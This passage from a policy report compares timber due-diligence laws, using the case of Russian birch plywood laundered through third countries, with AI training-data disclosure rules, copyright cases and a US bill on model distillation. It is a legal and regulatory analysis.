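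The extended duty didn't stop the trade. Earthsight reports that EU imports from Kazakhstan reached a new high in July 2024, two months after the Commission's decision. A Segezha representative said the duty "rather looks like legalisation". The European Commission's *EU Sanctions Alert* (2025) warned importers that paying the duty did not protect them from liability under the sanctions. The alert also listed warning signs, such as sudden growth in a country's plywood exports and illogical shipping routes.

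Traders also responded to enforcement by changing routes. According to Wood Central's *Russian Birch Still Flows into EU via China* (2025), Poland trained its customs officers to recognise Russian plywood, and illegal imports from China collapsed there, but volumes through Spain and Portugal multiplied. In November 2025, the EU imposed duties of 86.8% on Chinese hardwood plywood, with a rate of 43.2% for one exporter.

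The figures for 2026 suggest that the trade continues, but they don't show its size. Forest Trends reports that Russia sent almost 2,500 cubic metres of plywood to Turkey in August, 9.5% more than a year earlier. That is about a quarter of the monthly average for birch plywood in the year to June 2023, so the Turkish route has probably shrunk. Lesprom Network's *Exports of plywood from Russia to China expand 35% in June* suggests that the Chinese route may be growing, though China uses a lot of plywood itself. Lesprom Network's *Imports of plywood to EU fall 56% in May* covers all plywood, so it can't show what happened to birch.

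Estonian customs said in August 2025 that it had opened more than 100 cases of origin fraud over timber from Kazakhstan. In February 2026, Estonian producers were still complaining that laundered wood was priced 20% to 30% below the market. A Czech media investigation in July found that Siberian larch was arriving passed off as Chinese, and that shipments through China had risen from a few tonnes a year to hundreds.

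German authorities rarely test the wood itself. Between July 2022 and June 2026, the country's timber regulator made 155 checks focused on Russian and Belarusian wood, which led to 85 proceedings and 14 fines, according to the Bundestag document. Those checks covered sawn wood from China, Kazakhstan and Turkey, although the government also considers birch plywood a high-risk product. Over the same period, the regulator ordered 55 DNA tests and 22 isotope tests. It uses isotope tests for birch because birch species interbreed, which makes DNA tests unsuitable. German customs does no forensic tests of origin when it clears wood.

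The German government also said that customs data showed no significant imports of birch plywood from Kazakhstan or Turkey. But *The Russian plywood business* (Kerschbaumer, 2025) cites a newspaper report that almost 900 truckloads from Kazakhstan had reached Germany since the summer of 2022. Both could be true if the trucks cleared customs in Poland, because goods can then go on to Germany without another customs check. Poland's exports of birch plywood to the rest of the EU roughly doubled after the sanctions, and German buyers would have received those panels from a Polish company.

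## What timber due-diligence laws require of processed wood

A German company that buys birch panels from a Polish importer may never see the papers that came with them. Timber laws have to settle how much a buyer like this should know, and how much the importer should have found out first. The United States and the European Union have taken three approaches:

- The Lacey Act, a US wildlife law from 1900 that Congress extended to timber in 2008, bans trade in wood that someone harvested or sold in breach of another country's laws.
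- The EU Timber Regulation of 2010, which has applied since March 2013, requires due diligence from whichever company first places wood on the EU market.
- The EU Deforestation Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace the Timber Regulation on 30 December 2026, also requires the coordinates of every plot of land that the wood came from.

The differences are easiest to see with a single hypothetical product. A Chinese factory makes plywood by gluing thin faces of okoumé, a tropical wood from Gabon, onto a core of Chinese poplar. An importer sells the panels to a furniture maker, which turns them into cabinets and sells those to a shop.

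### Why the duty follows the tree

All three timber laws go by where the trees grew, although customs officers would normally treat this plywood as Chinese because it was made in China. The European Union's Deforestation Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), defines "country of production", where the raw material grew, separately from "country of origin", the customs term. The importer has to show that the okoumé was legal under Gabonese law, whatever happened to it in China.

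These laws target harm done in the forest, which pressing veneer in another country doesn't undo. If the due-diligence duty depended on the last country of processing, a trader could avoid it by sending logs through a foreign factory. EU sanctions on Russian wood have roughly this weakness.

The country of processing still matters as a warning sign. Under the Deforestation Regulation, importers must consider how complex the supply chain is and whether wood of unknown origin could have been mixed in. Authorities must act immediately if they learn of a possible attempt to evade the law, such as processing wood from a riskier country in a low-risk one. The EU classes Russia as high-risk and China as low-risk, so Russian birch pressed in China counts as high-risk wood.

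### The Lacey Act

The Lacey Act applies to everyone who trades in the wood. If a logger stole the okoumé from a national park in Gabon, the importer, the furniture maker and the shop could all break US law by selling it. Someone who knew the wood was illegal can go to prison for up to five years, with lighter penalties for someone who didn't know but would have known after taking due care. Due care means what a reasonably prudent person would do in the same circumstances, so a large importer of tropical wood has to do more than a small shop. The government can also seize illegal wood from an owner who did nothing wrong.

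The importer also has to file a declaration, which the US Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) has required since it began enforcement in April 2009, adding products in phases. The seventh and broadest phase includes plywood, laminated wood, handbags and matches, according to APHIS (2024). The importer needs the scientific name and place of harvest of each piece of wood, and APHIS's *File a Lacey Act Declaration* advises getting these from suppliers. For the invented panel, the declaration would name okoumé from Gabon and poplar from China. Quantities have to be in metric units such as cubic metres, and APHIS's *Lacey Act Declaration Requirements* lists "piece" and "board feet" as invalid. This makes volume reconciliation easier, because a count of panels doesn't show how much wood they contain.

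An importer who can't determine which species are in a board made of fibres or strands can write "composite" instead. APHIS says in *Special Use Designations* that it won't take enforcement action over the missing name if the importer uses the term truthfully and completes the rest of the declaration. This exception covers only the composite part of a product. APHIS requires the genus, species and country of harvest for all other components, so an importer must still declare them for an oak veneer on a fibreboard core. Plywood generally doesn't qualify, because its layers are sheets of identifiable wood.

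There is no such exception for the country of harvest. When importers don't know the country, or the wood may have come from several, APHIS requires them to name every possible country. A fibreboard importer could therefore lawfully declare "composite" from China, Russia and Vietnam without knowing how much wood came from each, or whether any came from Russia. That declaration would give an inspector very little information. Under a separate exception in APHIS's *Lacey Act Implementation Plan* (2020), products with only a minimal amount of plant material need no declaration.

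An importer can meet the declaration rules and still break the ban. But to prove a breach of the ban, the government has to show that someone violated a particular foreign law, which is difficult if the wood has passed through several countries.

### The EU Timber Regulation

The Timber Regulation also bans illegally harvested wood, but it gives most of the duties to the operator, the company that first places the wood on the EU market. In the example, the operator is the importer. It has to find out the species, quantity, supplier and country of harvest, and collect evidence that the harvest was legal. Where the risk varies within a country, it also has to find out the region or logging concession. It then has to assess the risk that the wood is illegal and reduce that risk to a negligible level. The furniture maker and the shop only have to record who sold them the wood and which businesses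 they sold it to.

An importer can break a timber due-diligence law even if nobody shows that the wood was illegal. If it bought okoumé from Gabon with no evidence about the concession the wood came from, and made no serious attempt to get any, a regulator can penalise it for poor due diligence. That failure is much easier to prove than theft from a particular forest. But due diligence consists mostly of collecting documents, and traders can pair genuine documents with the wrong wood.

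### The EU Deforestation Regulation

The Deforestation Regulation covers wood, cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber and soya. A covered product can be sold in the EU only if its raw materials come from land that has not been deforested since the end of 2020, their production was legal where it took place, and the operator filed a due diligence statement before the sale. For wood, the harvest must also not have degraded the forest, for example by turning a natural forest into a plantation.

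The importer of the hypothetical plywood would need coordinates for every plot that supplied okoumé or poplar. A single point is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, but a larger plot needs a polygon tracing its boundary. Coordinates must have at least six decimal places, or about 11 centimetres of latitude. The importer also needs the species, the quantity and the date or period of harvest, and must keep the evidence for five years.

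EUSTAFOR's *EUDR*, a guide from the European association of state forest companies, explains that furniture, particleboard and paper need coordinates for all their wood. If the importer can't practicably tell which species is in each component, it can list every species that may have been used, but a genus alone isn't enough. A fibreboard importer therefore has to provide information that the Lacey Act would let it leave out.

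The law exempts some products because of what the wood has been made into. In December 2025, the EU removed printed books and newspapers from its scope, so importers have to trace the trees used for blank paper but not for the same paper with text printed on it.

An operator that files a statement takes responsibility for the product. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a non-binding guide to the law, adds that the operator must be able to prove that its coordinates are correct, even if a supplier provided them. If a forest owner in Gabon gives an exporter false coordinates, it is the importer who breaks the regulation, because the regulation doesn't apply to producers who don't sell into the EU themselves.

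| | Lacey Act | EU Timber Regulation | EU Deforestation Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plywood importer must know | Species and countries of harvest | Species, country and sometimes concession, with evidence of legality | Species and every plot, with evidence of legality and no deforestation |
| What may stay unknown | The forest, and which of several countries supplied the wood | The exact plot | Which of the declared plots supplied which layer |
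| What the furniture maker must do | Take due care | Record suppliers and business customers | Record suppliers and business customers, and keep the importer's reference number |
| Who pays if the papers are false | Anyone who knew or should have known, and the owner of any seized wood | Mainly the importer | Mainly the importer, though authorities can order a shop to withdraw the product |

### Mixing

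A factory that buys from many suppliers rarely knows which log ended up in which panel. Some certification schemes handle this with mass balance. If 60% of the wood entering a factory meets the standard, the factory can sell 60% of its output as certified, whichever logs those products contain.

The Deforestation Regulation lets a factory mix wood from different plots only if every plot is known and compliant. If a batch contains wood from several hundred plots and one was deforested after 2020, the European Commission considers the whole batch non-compliant unless someone can separate out the wood from that plot, which isn't realistic once it has been made into plywood.

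This makes large batches risky. If each plot independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being non-compliant, a batch from 20 plots has about a 2% chance of including at least one non-compliant plot, and a batch from 500 plots has about a 39% chance. A factory therefore has a good reason to keep batches small or buy from fewer suppliers.

The Commission also explains how to declare wood from a store that never empties, such as a silo or a stack of logs. A factory that uses its oldest wood first can declare the sources of all the wood most recently added, going back to at least twice the store's capacity. For a stack that holds 1,000 cubic metres, this covers at least the last 2,000 cubic metres delivered. The factory can't ship 100 cubic metres and declare only enough plots to have produced that amount, because the shipment could contain wood from any of the other plots.

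An operator may declare more plots than supplied the shipment. The Commission calls this "declaration in excess" and allows it only where every plot is known and the wood has never been mixed with wood of unknown origin. The operator is responsible for every declared plot, so one non-compliant plot disqualifies the shipment even if none of the wood came from it. Declaring a whole region or country is generally not acceptable.

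### Lighter duties for later buyers

The original Deforestation Regulation would have made large furniture makers check that the importer had done its due diligence and then file their own statements. The Swedish government (September 2025) called such requirements "excessive and redundant" and argued that companies should be able to rely on their suppliers. The EU's computer system was also at risk of failing, because officials had badly underestimated how many statements companies would submit.

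The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* removed both duties in December 2025. A company that makes products entirely from wood already covered by a statement is now a "downstream operator". Only the first buyer after the importer has to collect the statement's reference number. In the example, the furniture maker keeps the number, and the shop keeps only the names of its supplier and any business customers. Large downstream companies also have to register, and they must verify the due diligence if someone submits a well-founded complaint about the product.

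Relying on the importer's statement saves several companies from repeating the same checks, but if the importer lies and nobody complains, no later buyer has to look for the lie. When cabinets arrive from China already assembled, however, whoever imports them is the operator and has to trace all the wood.

The amendment also reduced the duties of small forest owners and farmers in low-risk countries who sell their own products. They can file one declaration with an estimated annual quantity, and give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly identifies the land. An overestimate could allow someone else's wood to be sold under the declaration, much as an inflated harvest permit does. The EU plans to consider the risk of circumvention by these producers in a review due by June 2030.

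### Enforcement

In the best-known US case, the flooring retailer Lumber Liquidators pleaded guilty in 2015 to importing goods through false statements and to violating the Lacey Act. Its Chinese suppliers had made hardwood flooring from timber logged illegally in eastern Russia, and its import declarations gave a false species or source. According to the US Justice Department, some of the wood came with papers for a Russian logging concession where the claimed volume exceeded the legal limit by more than 800%. The company agreed to pay more than $13 million and accept five years of probation.

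In a later case involving plywood, a court in 2024 sentenced a Florida couple to 57 months in prison each and ordered them to forfeit about $42 million. They had shipped Chinese plywood through third countries to avoid import duties and falsely declared its species and harvest. The size of the penalty mostly reflects the unpaid duties, so it isn't a good guide to what illegal logging alone would cost an importer.

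Penalties under the Timber Regulation have often been small. In the first British prosecution, in 2017, a court fined the furniture retailer Lombok £5,000 over a sideboard from India. Most of Germany's checks on Russian and Belarusian wood led to no fine.

In 2015, Britain's timber regulator reviewed documents from 16 companies that imported Chinese plywood and found that 14 had inadequate due diligence. It also had 13 of their products examined under a microscope, and nine didn't match the declared species. The project was small and targeted a product known to be risky, so the failure rate doesn't apply to all importers. But it shows that companies could have a documented due diligence system and still not know what was in their plywood.

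The European Commission's 2021 evaluation found that the Timber Regulation had improved forest governance but had not achieved its main aims of curbing illegal logging and reducing the use of illegal timber in the EU. It also found that requiring only that timber be legal was not enough. If a government legally allowed a company to clear a forest, the Timber Regulation allowed the wood to be sold in the EU. This helps explain why the Deforestation Regulation has a separate test for deforestation.

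The new law requires each EU country to check, every year, at least 1% of the companies dealing in products from low-risk countries, 3% for standard-risk countries and 9% for high-risk ones, as well as 9% of the quantity of products from high-risk countries. If companies were chosen at random, each would face a check about once a century at the lowest rate and once every 11 years at the highest. An importer that passes off Russian birch as Chinese would therefore move from the 9% group to the 1% group. Authorities are supposed to choose companies by risk instead, which should help if they notice signs such as a sudden rise in a country's exports.

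If inspectors have questions about the documents, they can order anatomical, chemical or DNA analysis. The amended law lists these tests under checks on operators but not under checks on downstream companies, where it lists records and spot checks. For companies, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of annual EU turnover, and higher if needed to exceed the profit from the offence. Authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them.

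### Where the law stands in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the Deforestation Regulation's main duties do not yet apply, after two one-year postponements. Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test as palm oil giants risk violations* (2026) reported on 30 October that the rules were still due to take effect on 30 December. Large and medium-sized companies must comply from that date, and most smaller ones from 30 June 2027. Small companies get no extra time for products that the Timber Regulation already covers, including plywood.

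The Timber Regulation will still apply until the end of 2029 to timber produced before 29 June 2023 and placed on the market after the changeover. This is fair to companies with old stock, but it gives traders a reason to lie about when a tree was cut. Customs officers will need a statement's reference number before releasing imported goods, though the electronic link between customs systems and the EU's database of statements isn't due until December 2029.

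The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (May 2026) proposed no further changes to the law's main text, partly to give companies some certainty. The Commission also updated its guidance and proposed adding some products to the law's list, such as soluble coffee, and removing others, such as leather. The list was still under discussion in November, according to Defra's *The UK's approach to deforestation regulations* (2026).

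Defra, Britain's environment ministry, also plans to require coordinates from companies in Great Britain with a turnover above £1 million that use wood or the other six commodities. It expects the legislation in 2027. The British rules would at first require only that production was legal, and a deforestation test would follow. The EU law will apply in Northern Ireland.

### Cost and feasibility

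American hardwood exporters object most strongly to the requirement to provide coordinates. The American Hardwood Export Council (AHEC) points out that one shipment may contain wood from hundreds or thousands of small properties, and that a single container could require tens of thousands of data points. It argues that this discriminates against small landowners, since a company that buys from one large plantation has far less data to collect.

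Keeping track of whose logs went into which batch is probably a bigger obstacle than the amount of data, especially when logs pass through several yards before reaching a mill. A mill could avoid some of this tracking by declaring every plot that supplied its stack, but it would then be responsible for all of them. The location data for a shipment from 1,000 plots, each with a 20-point boundary, would be 20,000 points, or roughly half a megabyte of text, and the EU system accepts files of up to 25 megabytes. The Commission notes that people can record coordinates with a mobile phone, even without network coverage.

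The US government wants a broader exemption. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *European Commission Issues EU Deforestation Regulation Simplification Package* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture complained that producers in countries with negligible risk still had to provide statements and "onerous geolocation data". The law already lets companies that buy from low-risk countries skip most of the risk assessment if they have checked for mixing and circumvention, but they still need the coordinates.

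A complete exemption for countries with little deforestation would give anyone laundering wood a reason to claim it came from one of them, as exporters of Russian plywood did with Kazakhstan, though it is reasonable to question why a sawmill in such a country should have to map every supplier. A false claim about a country is also harder to check than one about a plot, because an inspector can visit a plot or look at it on a satellite image.

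A satellite image of the reported coordinates can show that a forest is still standing, but not that the wood in a panel came from it. It may also not show the illegal logging of a few valuable okoumé trees, which the law doesn't count as deforestation. A trader could attach the coordinates of a well-managed forest to wood from somewhere else. Authorities could look for this by adding up the quantities from each plot across all statements, but companies have to report only the total quantity of a product, not how much came from each plot. If a statement lists 500 plots, nobody can tell from it whether one of them supplied more wood than it could produce.

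The European Commission expects the changes made to the law since 2024 to cut companies' annual compliance costs by about 75% from the original level. It estimates the law's benefits at about €7 billion a year, from avoiding 208,000 hectares of deforestation and 49 million tons of greenhouse gas emissions. That area is about 5% of the more than 4 million hectares cleared each year for the seven commodities between 2015 and 2020. Both the savings and the benefits are forecasts for a law that no company has yet had to follow, and the benefits depend on importers' statements being true.

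There is better evidence that the law has already changed how producers keep records. The Commission cites a Forest Trends count of more than 60 government initiatives linked to the law in at least 25 producer countries. Ghana has mapped thousands of cocoa farms and linked them to export data, and Ethiopia has a similar system for coffee. A bag of coffee is easier to trace than plywood, though, because it usually contains one crop and goes through fewer factories.

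## What AI law requires developers to disclose and prove

AI disclosure laws require developers to describe their training data, and sometimes to name any model that generated it, but most don't clearly require them to identify the original texts that the model rewrote. By contrast, the EU's new timber law requires plywood importers to trace the wood back to the land where the trees grew, however many factories it passed through.

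### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the required form, which covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the level of detail depends on the type of source, to protect trade secrets. For scraped data, for example, a large provider lists only the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken.

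The provider must state whether it created synthetic data or had someone else create it, including through distillation. If so, it must name any general-purpose model on the market that generated the data and link to that model's own summary if there is one. For other models, such as its own unreleased ones, it must give a general description.

In the running case, Developer B would name Developer A's teacher and link to its summary, which would name the paraphrasing model. A reader could trace the models back but might never reach the archive, because the form has no question about the texts that the paraphrasing model rewrote. For the general description of the training data, the European Commission (2025) asks about the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", by which point the archive had become a set of paraphrases. Developer A could argue that it trained only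 on synthetic text. The Commission could reply that Developer A scraped the newspaper's site to obtain training material, so the site belongs in the list of scraped domains. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, but the form doesn't specify which reading applies.

Synthetic data from third parties is even harder to trace. A developer that downloads a published synthetic dataset would presumably list it as a public dataset, without having to name the model that generated it. For the German-English model that used NVIDIA's rewritten code, for example, a reader would have to look up how NVIDIA made the data.

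Developer B may not owe a summary at all. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A common estimate of training computation is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose Developer B starts from a model with 8 billion parameters that another company trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the one-third threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 300,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/17,000 of the threshold. The threshold spares small companies from paperwork over minor changes, but distillation can change a model substantially with very little computation.

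The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's preamble says that the Commission's AI Office should check whether a provider has published an adequate summary without assessing each work for copyright compliance. The newspaper could alert the Commission to a misleading summary, but it shouldn't expect the Commission to find out whether Developer A used its archive.

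### California's AB 2013

California's law requires less disclosure about synthetic data but covers more developers. Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers to publish a high-level summary covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of their datasets (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, with no minimum size, and to fine-tuning that materially changes how a system works. Developer B would therefore probably have to publish a summary even if its fine-tuning fell far below the EU threshold.

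On synthetic data, a developer only has to state whether it used any. The statute defines synthetic data generation as making artificial data from "seed data", but does not require the developer to identify the seed data. The duty to name the sources of datasets might help the newspaper more, because it covers datasets used in the system's "development". Developer A arguably used the archive to develop its model even though it never trained on the articles. But the statute introduces the whole list as documentation of the data used "to train" the system, so a court would have to decide which phrase controls.

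Published summaries tend to be very general. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. This shows that OpenAI used synthetic data, but not how much went into any particular model. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also names only broad groups. An illustrator might find a dataset and a collection period to look into, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

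AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law.

xAI has asked the courts to block the law, in a case against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, that the statute is too vague, and that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual disclosures about a product and that xAI hasn't identified any specific secret it would have to publish. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* adds that the state claims an important governmental interest in transparency.

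On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI, finding that the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The duty to publish remains in force. One appeal judge asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. California has so far answered that the law requires only high-level descriptions. That answer may help save the law, but it would make it harder to insist later that Developer A name a particular newspaper.

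### What lawsuits have uncovered

Copyright owners have learned far more from lawsuits than from public summaries. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. Their complaint relied partly on the company's acknowledgement that it had trained on the Pile, a public dataset that included pirated books. Internal records and testimony then showed that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from two online libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

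The authors didn't have to show that Claude retained anything from their books, because the settlement concerned the copies Anthropic downloaded. Anthropic couldn't have avoided that claim by paraphrasing the books before training. The same would apply to the newspaper's archive if Developer A obtained it unlawfully.

Courts have also let copyright owners search the training data. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI provided computers on which the newspapers' lawyers and experts could look for the newspapers' articles. The lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching that month. In a related case brought by authors, the parties agreed to rules requiring a secure room, a computer without internet access and limits on what visitors could copy.

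Such a search would probably fail against Developer A if the newspaper looked only for its own sentences, because the paraphrases share little of their wording. The newspaper would have to ask for Developer A's record of where it got the articles, the files it gave the paraphrasing model and the prompts it used. The newspaper would also have to ask early, since a company may not keep intermediate files after training.

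American courts allow this kind of discovery only once a lawsuit is under way, and a judge can dismiss a complaint that doesn't make the claim plausible. Weak evidence from a membership test may therefore be more useful at the start of a case than at trial. The same may be true of website logs showing that Developer A's software downloaded the archive.

### Training on rewritten headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is the closest American case to Developer A's paraphrasing, though people did the rewriting. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Ross wanted to train a competing search engine and asked for a licence. According to the law firm Finnegan, Thomson Reuters refused, and Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, whose freelance lawyers received a guide to writing legal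 questions from headnotes. The guide told them not to simply copy and paste.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) writes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled by how well they answered it. The passages labelled "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its system on them, so the system received questions derived from the headnotes.

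Similarity between a question and a headnote doesn't prove copying, because both might follow the opinion, which anyone may use. The trial judge therefore compared all three texts. Ross's own expert had stated that the questions for a batch of 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. The judge reviewed the batch and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes, or 79%. The judge called the resemblance "strong circumstantial evidence of actual copying", as quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

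The newspaper could use the same method. If it was the only source to report two cracked supports instead of three, a paraphrase that mentions two probably came from its article. But the newspaper would need the paraphrases themselves. Thomson Reuters had the memos, so nobody had to find traces of the headnotes in Ross's search engine.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling against Ross. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair use, because Ross used them for a highly similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first such ruling on AI training by a US appeals court. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the infringement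 as Ross's use of "material derived from" the headnotes.

The ruling is good evidence that rewriting a work before training is not a defence in itself. It is weaker authority on whether a developer is responsible for a contractor's copying, because on appeal Ross did not dispute its responsibility or that LegalEase had copied headnotes. A judge might also weigh fair use differently for Developer A, because its teacher generates new text, while Ross's system only retrieved existing passages.

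Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Merger could matter a lot for news, because there are few ways to report that a council closed a bridge on Tuesday. The newspaper would therefore have a stronger claim over a long investigation than over a short factual item.

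### Presuming that a work was used

Courts in most of continental Europe give the parties much less access to each other's files than American courts do. A copyright owner there may never see the training data, which is one reason European politicians have proposed shifting the burden of proof.

French senators introduced a bill in December 2025 under which an AI system would be presumed to have used a protected work if evidence from its development, deployment or output made that use plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the system hadn't used the work. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for developers to list the protected works they use, and for a rebuttable presumption of use against those that don't meet transparency duties. The resolution isn't binding, and the Commission would have to propose legislation before the Parliament and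 national governments could adopt it.

Developers object that they would have to prove a work is absent from trillions of tokens, and might have to reveal trade secrets to do it. Supporters answer that only the developer has the records. A presumption's fairness depends largely on what evidence triggers it. If the trigger were the hypothetical test that correctly flagged three developers and wrongly flagged 19, most of those who had to rebut the presumption would be innocent. A court could accept that if the presumption were easy to rebut, for instance if a developer could let an independent expert search the training files in confidence.

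The presumption is harder for an honest company to rebut when training data has been transformed. Developer B could open all its files and show that they contain none of the newspaper's articles, but it couldn't show what Developer A's teacher model had learned from. The French bill, as introduced, doesn't mention paraphrased or synthetic data. If "use" includes upstream use, Developer B would need Developer A's cooperation to defend itself. If it doesn't, Developer B could rebut the presumption by searching its own files, even though that search wouldn't detect a connection to the articles through the teacher.

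### Models built from unlawfully processed personal data

Data protection law already places much of the burden on the developer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company that decides how to use personal data must be able to demonstrate that it complies. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published an opinion on what happens when a developer breaks this law while building a model. It guides regulators and considers three situations:

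- If the same company builds and uses a model that still contains personal data, regulators should judge case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too.
- If a different company deploys such a model, it should make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer built it unlawfully. This includes looking at the source of the data and at any findings by regulators or courts.
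- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to operating it, and the earlier breach doesn't make that operation unlawful. The deployer must still have a lawful basis for any new personal data it processes.

The second situation is the closest AI law comes to due diligence on timber. The check should be more thorough where the risks to people are greater. A hospital that adopts Developer A's teacher would have to ask where the teacher's training data came from, and couldn't treat Developer A's declaration of compliance as conclusive. The opinion applies less directly to Developer B, which collects the teacher's answers but doesn't deploy it. If an answer names a patient and a diagnosis, Developer B is processing personal data itself and needs its own legal basis.

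A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it, whether by extraction or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A distilled student might meet this test more easily than its teacher, because Borkar and colleagues found that students memorised far less. But a low rate of memorisation over ordinary web text doesn't show that a particular diagnosis can't be extracted.

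If Developer B's student model is anonymous, a regulator might not object to its use, even with complete proof that the archive was a source further up the training chain. Developer A could still face a penalty for its own breach. Regulators can fine a developer, restrict processing, or order it to erase a dataset or the whole model.

### American bills on distillation

The United States has no law specifically against distilling someone else's model. The main proposal is the House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283). It concerns the link between student and teacher models, so it would not help anyone trace the archive even if it passed.

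The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed-source model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another AI model. The querying must also get around access controls, use false or unauthorised credentials, or break terms that specifically prohibit using the outputs this way. Training that complies with the owner's terms isn't an attack.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, pattern, timing and focus on particular abilities, from coordination between accounts, and from how well the queries fit another model's development schedule. The government could therefore rely on request logs without a successful test of the finished student model. But a company running a large evaluation shortly before launching its own product could show several of the same signs. The bill would require officials to examine the strengths and weaknesses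 of different detection methods. That review would be a good time to measure how often this happens.

The bill covers only American-owned closed models and is aimed at foreign entities, so it wouldn't apply if Developers A and B were both American. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to assess which foreign entities had carried out attacks. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would also create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions. One possible sanction is being placed on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

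The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 after a session on 22 April 2026, the policy research institute IAPS reports in *AI Distillation Attacks*. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would cost $35 million through 2031 if Congress provides the money. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. Hansen concedes that companies can get around Entity List sanctions by opening new accounts.

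The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but argues its definition is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Providers write those terms, so a private company could in effect help decide which foreign researchers the government treats as attackers.

Congress is also considering less punitive measures. An October proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology issue guidance, Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. A separate bill would let developers share information about attacks, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. Shared logs could reveal a buyer who spreads its requests across several providers. The executive branch could use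 the Entity List without a new law. But Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that it had not done so over distillation by mid-October, a month after American agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies.

### Who owns a model's answers

Providers want new legislation partly because copyright may give them little protection. In 2025, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office had concluded earlier that year that a prompt alone generally doesn't make the user the author of the output. If the teacher's answers have no human author, Developer B can copy them without infringing Developer A's copyright.

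Developer A could still sue for breach of contract if Developer B had agreed not to train on the answers. That claim is weaker if Developer B bought the answers from a reseller or found them in a public dataset, because Developer B may never have accepted the terms. Federal laws on computer access and trade secrets might also apply, but the Center for Data Innovation thinks they are probably inadequate against large, state-linked campaigns.

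An answer that has no copyright of its own can still contain someone else's copyrighted text. If the teacher reproduces three paragraphs of an investigation from the archive, the newspaper still owns the copyright in those paragraphs, and Developer B may infringe it by copying them. But the newspaper probably has no claim if the answer is only "Because inspectors found structural damage."

### When better proof would not help

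Some complaints fail because nobody can prove what happened. Others would fail even if the developer admitted everything.

| Complaint | Why it may be hard to prove | Why the conduct may be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper: Developer A copied the archive | Developer A holds the copies and prompts | Fair use or a European copyright exception may apply |
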